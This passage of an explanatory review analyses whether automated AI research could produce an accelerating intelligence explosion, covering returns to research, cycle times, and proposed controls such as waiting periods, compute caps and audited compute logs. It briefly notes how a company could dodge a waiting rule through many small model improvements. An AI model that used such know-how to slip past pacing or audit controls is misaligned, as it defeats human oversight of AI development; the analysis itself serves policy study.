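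Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter for this reason, from 4 to 3. If they had cut it threefold at that step and kept their other adjustments, their median would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. They defend the smaller cut partly by arguing that companies have not been able to run more experiments at the scale of their best models, because those models grew along with the companies' compute. Software improved anyway, which is hard to explain if the number of such experiments strictly limits progress.

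Eth and Davidson also reply that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more experiments. Results from small experiments can also predict those of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could catch errors before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early, and that work on prompts and tools needs little compute.

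Better selection of ideas has some experimental support. In Ji and Ding's tests, comparing proposals before running one saved somewhat less than half of the training runs, but a rapidly growing workforce would need the savings to keep increasing. Reducing the compute each experiment needs helps less if researchers must test ideas at the scale of the newest model. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms do not increase the number of those tests researchers can run, because the algorithms improve the experiments and the newest model in the same proportion.

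Some algorithms are valuable only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect. They add that researchers may have found scale-dependent methods because compute was growing, and might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

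### Data and coordination

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that scale-dependent algorithms could halve r and "very plausibly" block acceleration. It treats scale dependence as a compute problem and argues that data bottlenecks would only delay acceleration. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it does not require an ever-larger supply of data.

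Data quality is harder to sustain. Companies now improve their training data partly by drawing on human experts' knowledge, and an AI that surpassed those experts would have to produce better examples than any it had seen. Current models also learned today's methods from millions of posts and programs written by people. A method that AI had just invented would have no such record, so AI might be worse at using its own discoveries than at using established human methods.

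Forethought replies that these handicaps would apply at every stage. If every doubling takes 50% longer, successive doublings still get shorter if they would have without the handicaps. In the research equation, θ falls and r stays the same. Forethought would be surprised if the handicaps more than doubled the time the acceleration takes. But this argument depends on the handicaps staying constant. If good data become harder to make as AI moves further beyond human knowledge, β rises and r falls.

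*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, presents the opposing view. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, argues that AI research involves many skills that nobody has written down, such as judging which experiments are worthwhile and running enormous computing clusters. Recording experts at work would take months, and the first attempt would probably fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, says a shortage of human experts already limits this work.

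Much of this disagreement is about how soon AI could take over all the research, and Forethought agrees that missing data might delay that. Once AI can do all the research, Reed's objection applies mainly to new kinds of work. Forethought expects new paradigms to overcome any remaining data shortage, but Reed doubts that even a very good automated researcher would help much in inventing them.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the loop to become less efficient as it grows. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that thousands of agents based on similar models will tend to propose similar solutions. In an early example from METR's speedrun tests, one agent mostly recombined the same few settings.

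Lambert also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about work that people or machines share. If a fraction *s* of a project must happen in sequence, *n* workers can speed it up by at most

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}$$

If the sequential share of the work, *s*, is 5%, 100 agents finish about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than 20 times as fast. Better AI could sustain acceleration only by shortening the sequential part too.

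Lambert also points out that people can supervise only so many agents and that managers compete for compute. Both limits apply more to present laboratories than to a fully automated one. Taking people out of the research would remove the first, although Lambert expects AI models to have similar trouble coordinating large numbers of agents. Someone would still have to decide how to allocate billions of dollars of compute.

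### Measuring the strength of the loop

Lambert doubts that an agent good at lowering one measure, such as loss, will also be good at building its successor. Cunningham and colleagues make this concern more precise by splitting the loop into links. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, the strength of the whole loop is:

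$$\text{loop strength}=d+a\times b$$

The direct effect, *d*, is the percentage change in the rate at which researchers find further improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and AI's capabilities are held constant. It equals 1 − β in the research equation. Efficiency also has an indirect effect, because a 1% rise in efficiency raises AI's capabilities by *a*%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of improvement by *b*%. Progress accelerates if the total effect, *d* + *ab*, exceeds 1.

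If *d* is 0.5, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, the loop strength is 0.9 and progress slows. Raising *b* to 0.7 brings the loop strength to 1.06 and progress accelerates. Because the links in a route multiply, a very weak link can break the route, for example if capable AI cannot improve algorithms without more experiments. Other routes add further products to the sum, such as better AI earning revenue that buys more chips, although a fixed stock of chips rules out that route.

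Only capabilities that help with AI research belong in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Algorithmic progress could accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's usefulness for other work, especially if the gains were in tasks that a computer can check. A narrow acceleration could also improve broad capabilities, for example if it produced a method that let AI learn new jobs from very few examples.

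The acceleration may be temporary if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and further improvements to it can never bring the total saving above 50%.

To compare the loop with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote the condition as a product of three factors that must exceed 1. The first is r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The second is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5. One point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research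 productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They then estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but appeared to be strengthening.

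The average gain of 9% per point is probably too high, because it relies on the staff's own estimates and because labour is only one input to research. But recent gains could be above the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. It would be about 8% with Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, which is below even the 9% average, and about 31% with an r of 0.5.

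Later evidence mostly fits a loop below the threshold. Google DeepMind's capability index kept rising at a steady rate while AI wrote most of the company's code changes. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is evidence against this, but its cause is unclear. OpenAI reported in July that the share of research compute it used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would imply a lower r unless algorithms improved correspondingly faster.

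In a separate estimate published on 27 October 2026, Tadepalli divides research into tasks that depend on one another. The usual research equation, by contrast, implies that enough first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher. Tadepalli asks whether AI's efficiency and capability are both improving fast enough to sustain acceleration. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to spread the same total work across more tasks.

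AI's efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. Comparing the logarithms of these rates gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 from the growing length of tasks AI can complete, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns must exceed 1 for acceleration to continue, and they did in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published evidence.

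If AI did all the research, only the efficiency condition would remain, and it held in 56% of simulations. The model leaves out compute for training and experiments. Cutting the efficiency estimates threefold to account for experiments would bring even the top of their range below 1. The rate of efficiency growth alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so companies could narrow the dispute considerably by publishing that rate.

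### Why maize is a loose comparison

Most central estimates of r for AI software lie between 0.8 and 2 before adjusting them down for fixed compute. The estimates for US maize are 0.14 and 0.22, but several differences between the two cases make the gap hard to interpret.

Researchers measured progress in different units, such as tonnes per hectare for maize yield and the compute needed to reach a fixed result for software efficiency. The choice of unit can change r. For example, measuring software by the square root of its efficiency would halve the r obtained from the same record. For an automated laboratory, the relevant unit is how much research a chip can do, but most estimates use the compute needed for training. Maize has no equivalent unit, because better maize does not do breeding research. An r of 1 therefore separates acceleration from slowdown in an automated laboratory but has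 no special significance for maize.

The measures of effort are not comparable either. Bloom and colleagues divided spending on maize research by wages, while the AI estimates are based on counts of authors, employees or chess tests. Growing compute probably produced some of the software gains attributed to researchers in these estimates, just as fertiliser and cooler weather raised yields without better seed.

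Maize improvement and AI research may also be at different stages. US maize yields only about tripled between 1960 and 2015, and the Nebraska fields that Rizzo and colleagues studied were already fairly close to their modelled maximum. Computer-vision efficiency doubled about 13 times in ten years, and nobody knows how far software is from its limits. Returns on AI research could fall towards those for maize as the field matures, but r for computer chips stayed at about 5 for more than four decades.

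## A fully automated AI laboratory: how cycle time would limit its speed

In the research equation, every discovery helps with the next one immediately. In a real laboratory, a better pretraining method would help only after the next base model had been trained, which now takes months. That delay limits how quickly progress can accelerate, even if r is well above 1.

### Retraining each new model

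Tom Davidson estimated this effect in a rough Forethought research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). He starts from how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. When AI does all the research, the pace is proportional to *A* to the power λ − β, so that number is 1/(λ − β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, it is five, which is also Davidson's central estimate. He thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

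Retraining adds a second step to the cycle, and the overall pace doubles only when both steps take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research time. A sixth can halve the training time if the laboratory uses it to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a more capable model with the same compute, as it normally would. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

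Progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If the pace doubles after every five software doublings, each software doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and an infinite series of them would take 7.7 times as long as the first. If the pace doubles after every six, each takes 11% less time and the series takes 9.2 times as long as the first, an increase of about 20%. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace would have doubled with every software doubling without retraining, it doubles with every second one when retraining is included, and the series takes 71% longer.

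Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, in which the delay was much larger. It begins just after a laboratory has trained the first AI that can do all the research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. Half of the compute then goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table shows how many months capability takes to reach infinity in the model. In reality, progress would meet some other limit first.

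| Software doublings per doubling of pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A 100-day run makes the process about three times as long, and a 30-day run about twice as long. Progress is delayed because new training adds to a large amount of earlier training. After 60 days, better algorithms make each new calculation worth four of the original ones, but the model's total effective training has grown by only 60%. Dividing the compute also slows research from the start.

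The two results differ because they are based on different training times at the moment of full automation. In the simple analysis, the laboratory shortens its training runs as AI gradually takes over research, so the runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, runs still take 100 days at that point. The threefold delay is therefore more plausible if full automation arrives suddenly. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2026 at three to four months, so there is little sign yet that companies are shortening them.

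Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining prove large. Those improvements, which the spreadsheet with retraining leaves out, include better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and more efficient ways to run an existing model.

### Growth in steps

Davidson's simple analysis allows training time to keep halving without limit. Ord's paper for Forethought examines what happens if there is a limit. Ord distinguishes continuous models, in which each gain starts compounding immediately, from stepwise models, in which a gain has no effect on research until the cycle ends.

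The difference between stepwise and continuous growth matters little when cycles are very short. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a continuous curve describes it well enough. The difference matters more in AI development, where steps can last months or years.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to the square of its current level. In a continuous model, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. In a stepwise model with one-year cycles, it rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date. Ord finds that capability also stays finite when progress is smooth but depends on the level one cycle earlier, so the finite result comes from the delay rather than the jumps.

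Ord then allows the cycle time to change. Let $T_n$ be the length of cycle *n* and $A_n$ the level of capability at its end. Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_n\to\infty$$

The first condition is that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. Otherwise, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite on that date. The second is that capability eventually passes every level as cycles accumulate. If it has a ceiling, no number of cycles can raise it past that ceiling. When both conditions hold, capability passes every level before some finite date.

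Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of the current capability level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth cycle, just over two years in, it is a number with 620 digits. Growth is still not singular, because the cycle times add up to infinity.

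Now suppose the cycles shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year, and cycle *n* adds only 1/*n* to capability. These cycle times add up to about 100.6 years, so growth is singular. Yet capability rises by only about 10 units in the first ten years. Knowing whether growth is singular is therefore little help in predicting how fast it will be over any period that people could plan for.

A falling doubling time does not prove that growth is singular either. In the example that runs from 1 to 3,263,442, the average doubling time falls from a year in the first cycle to about a month in the fifth, although every cycle takes a year. If an AI's monthly growth rate started at 10% and rose by 10 percentage points each month, its capability would increase about 310-fold in a year but would never become infinite.

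The choice of measure can also mislead. Engineers sometimes rate a system by its average time between failures. An infinite average means only that the system is 100% reliable. Ord thinks METR's time horizon could become infinite in much the same way, while the AI still lacked abilities such as learning on the job.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

Ord illustrates the theorem with a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In his example, AI researchers develop faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, by which point computing speed is infinite.

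Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the total time can be finite even if speed does not double with each generation. If the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, the cycles last 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and the total is about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite, and speed does not become infinite in a finite time.

Besides thinking, the laboratory would have to make new chips, train models and run experiments, all of which take time. Both versions assume that faster thinking shortens the whole cycle, including these steps. Ord considers it very unlikely that any important loop could become arbitrarily short. An agent can already change its own instructions in seconds, but such loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Dairy breeders faced a similar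 minimum cycle time, because a bull is about 1.75 years old before its first calves can be born.

Suppose no cycle in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The cycles then last 2, 1 and 0.5 years, and every later cycle lasts 0.25 years. After four years, the laboratory has completed five doublings, so its computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, it completes four doublings a year, which makes its computers 16 times faster each year. They are 512 times as fast as at the start after five years and 8,192 times as fast after six.

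A floor on cycle time therefore rules out singular growth but not very fast growth. If each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, growth accelerates while the cycles get shorter and becomes exponential once they reach the floor. If the gain per cycle also increases, growth can keep accelerating. In either case, capability may later level off for another reason. Ord adds that AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress each year, even without further acceleration.

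The example is also optimistic in assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Chip development has needed more and more researchers and money. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the one before, the researchers' added speed would only offset the extra work, and every cycle would take two years.

### How quickly an extra gain can multiply

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines this increasing difficulty with a delay. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for the average number of people that each infected person infects. Burtsev defines a similar number, *R*, for improvements in AI:

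$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises. (Whitfill and Wu used σ for a different quantity, the elasticity of substitution.) Suppose a 1% gain in capability could make research 2% more productive, 60% of that benefit reaches the next model, and research becomes 0.8% harder. Then *R* is 2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 1.5.

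A small extra gain leads to larger ones in later cycles if *R* is above 1, but its effect fades if *R* is below 1. In the simplest fully automated laboratory, the benefit is λ and the added difficulty is β, so *R* equals λ/β, which is r. The threshold is therefore the same as in the research equation, but the model adds a delay before an improvement leads to better research. Burtsev assumes this delay is half a year in the main scenarios.

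More chips or researchers increase research throughput, the amount of research the laboratory does per unit of time. When throughput is low, raising it also speeds up amplification. When it is very high, each extra gain has its full effect almost as soon as the delay is over, so the gain multiplies by *R* once per delay. Its growth rate cannot exceed:

$$\text{maximum growth rate}=\frac{\ln R}{\text{delay}}$$

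If *R* is 1.5, ln *R* is 0.405. A six-month delay then limits the growth rate to 0.81 a year, so an extra gain becomes at most 2.25 times as large in a year. A one-month delay allows a rate of up to 4.9 a year, or 130-fold growth. These figures describe the laboratory's lead over the path it would otherwise have followed, not its total capability.

The table uses Burtsev's equation to show how much an extra gain grows in a year when *R* is 1.5. A throughput of 1 means capability rises fast enough to make research about 2.7 times as hard each year.

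| Research throughput | No delay | One-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65-fold | 1.56-fold | 1.34-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 10.4-fold | 1.97-fold |
| Unlimited | no limit | 130-fold | 2.25-fold |

The delay makes little difference at low throughput but largely determines the result at high throughput, where a laboratory with a six-month delay would gain little from more chips unless they also shortened the cycle.

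Throughput affects how fast capability rises but not whether *R* exceeds 1, so rapid progress does not prove amplification. A company with many more chips could improve its models quickly even if each improvement did little to help with the next. Higher throughput could also explain the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. Conversely, *R* can rise above 1 with no visible change. With an *R* of 1.05 and a six-month delay, an extra gain would grow by at most 10% a year, too little to detect in most measurements of AI progress.

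Feedback can also speed up progress when *R* is below 1. In Burtsev's baseline, AI does not help with research and takes 24 years to get halfway to the limit of its current methods. In a scenario with weak feedback, *R* never reaches 1, but AI reaches the halfway point 2.7 years sooner. Because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, Burtsev chose values to illustrate different outcomes, and these figures are not forecasts.

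*R* can also fall after passing 1. In Burtsev's model, research becomes much harder as a method approaches its limit, which eventually ends the amplification. A new architecture could move the limit and restart the amplification.

Several companies together can sustain amplification that none could sustain alone. Suppose each of two companies has an internal *R* of 0.7, and each unit of improvement at one adds 0.4 units at the other through published research, hiring or shared tools. If both make an extra gain of 1 unit, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units from the next cycle. The combined *R* is 1.1, so the gains grow.

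### Reporting cycle times

To detect amplification, researchers would have to follow improvements through several cycles and check whether each one helped produce more improvement than the last. Public release dates can't show this because they are a poor guide to cycle times. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

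A useful report would state when a company started and finished training each model, when the model first helped with research, and when its contributions reached a successor. The length of the training runs alone would leave out any time spent waiting for tests or for chips to become available.

Audits of companies' compute use could supply some of these dates. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job and, for any job that runs a model internally, record which model it used and when. An outside auditor would verify a public summary, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen say the same records could verify limits on the use of new models for research. The records could also show how soon a model started to help with research after it was trained.

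A cycle time that kept falling would be an early warning of an explosion, and one that stayed at three months would rule out the most extreme forecasts for as long as it lasted. But reported cycle times would not show whether an explosion had begun. Ord's first condition depends on how short the cycles eventually become, which no finite series of cycles can establish. Near the threshold, small differences in returns or cycle times also lead to very different outcomes, and measures of AI capability are noisy.

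### Waiting periods

A government could also impose a minimum cycle time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, included a limit on recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under his proposal, a model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. He suggests an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially.

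Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could lengthen over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The table adds a 90-day wait, rounded to a quarter of a year, to every cycle in Solomonoff's example. It shows how many years pass before each new generation starts work, assuming no research happens during the wait.

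| Doubling | Original example | Three-month floor | 90-day wait | Floor and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2nd | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 3rd | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 5th | 3.88 | 4.00 | 5.13 | 5.25 |
| 10th | 4.00 | 5.25 | 6.50 | 7.75 |
| 20th | 4.00 | 7.75 | 9.00 | 12.75 |

The wait alone rules out singular growth, because no cycle can be shorter than 90 days. It also slows improvement more as cycles get shorter. It lengthens the first cycle by only an eighth, but if the other work shrinks to three months, the wait doubles the cycle time and cuts yearly improvement from 16-fold to fourfold.

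Burtsev's formula gives a similar result. With an *R* of 1.5, adding three months to a six-month delay lowers the maximum yearly growth of an extra gain from 2.25-fold to 1.7-fold, while adding them to a one-month delay lowers it from 130-fold to 3.4-fold. The added wait slows amplification but doesn't stop it, because *R* is still 1.5.

### Why the delay may be small

Both calculations may overstate how much the wait would slow progress. In Solomonoff's example, the older generation could keep working while the new one waits. It thinks half as fast, so it would complete half the work the new generation would have done. Each early wait would then delay progress by about six weeks instead of three months. If the three-month floor comes from training time, the older generation might train the next model during the wait, and the later cycles would hardly slow down.

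More detailed models also predict modest delays. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a simulation from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The total delay was between two and three times as long as one wait, because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly less capable than the new one.

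The group's estimates are similar. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay caused by a wait of 60 to 90 days that begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. The median delay is about two months for full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all office work. These estimates are very uncertain and rely on the simulation's assumptions about how much a slightly better model helps.

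Other improvement loops would continue too. Researchers could still give an older model better tools, train it further or use it to run experiments. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Better methods would accumulate during the delay, and the run could then use them all at once.

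For this reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes restricting the use of new models but not their training. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety tests until a fixed period had passed, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue throughout, but researchers would always work with a version at least that old. This lag matters more when progress is faster. If a model's research ability doubles every year, a 90-day-old version is about 16% less productive than the newest one. If it doubles every three months, the older version is half as productive.

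The rule also needs a definition of "significantly greater" capability. If the wait applied only to large jumps, a company could avoid it by improving its model in many small steps. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up.

Critics of the proposal disagree about what to do instead. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is far too short. Even if superintelligence were six generations away and all research stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 12 weeks. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

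Limiting compute might cause a longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping AI capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) say they would ideally combine a cap with a deployment lag, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run.

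If one country waits, its rivals could also catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, additional chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the US could recover lost time faster. The argument depends on the US keeping its advantage in chips, and it is weaker if cycle time limits progress. In Burtsev's model with a six-month delay, raising throughput from 10 to unlimited increases the yearly growth of an extra gain only from 1.97-fold to 2.25-fold.
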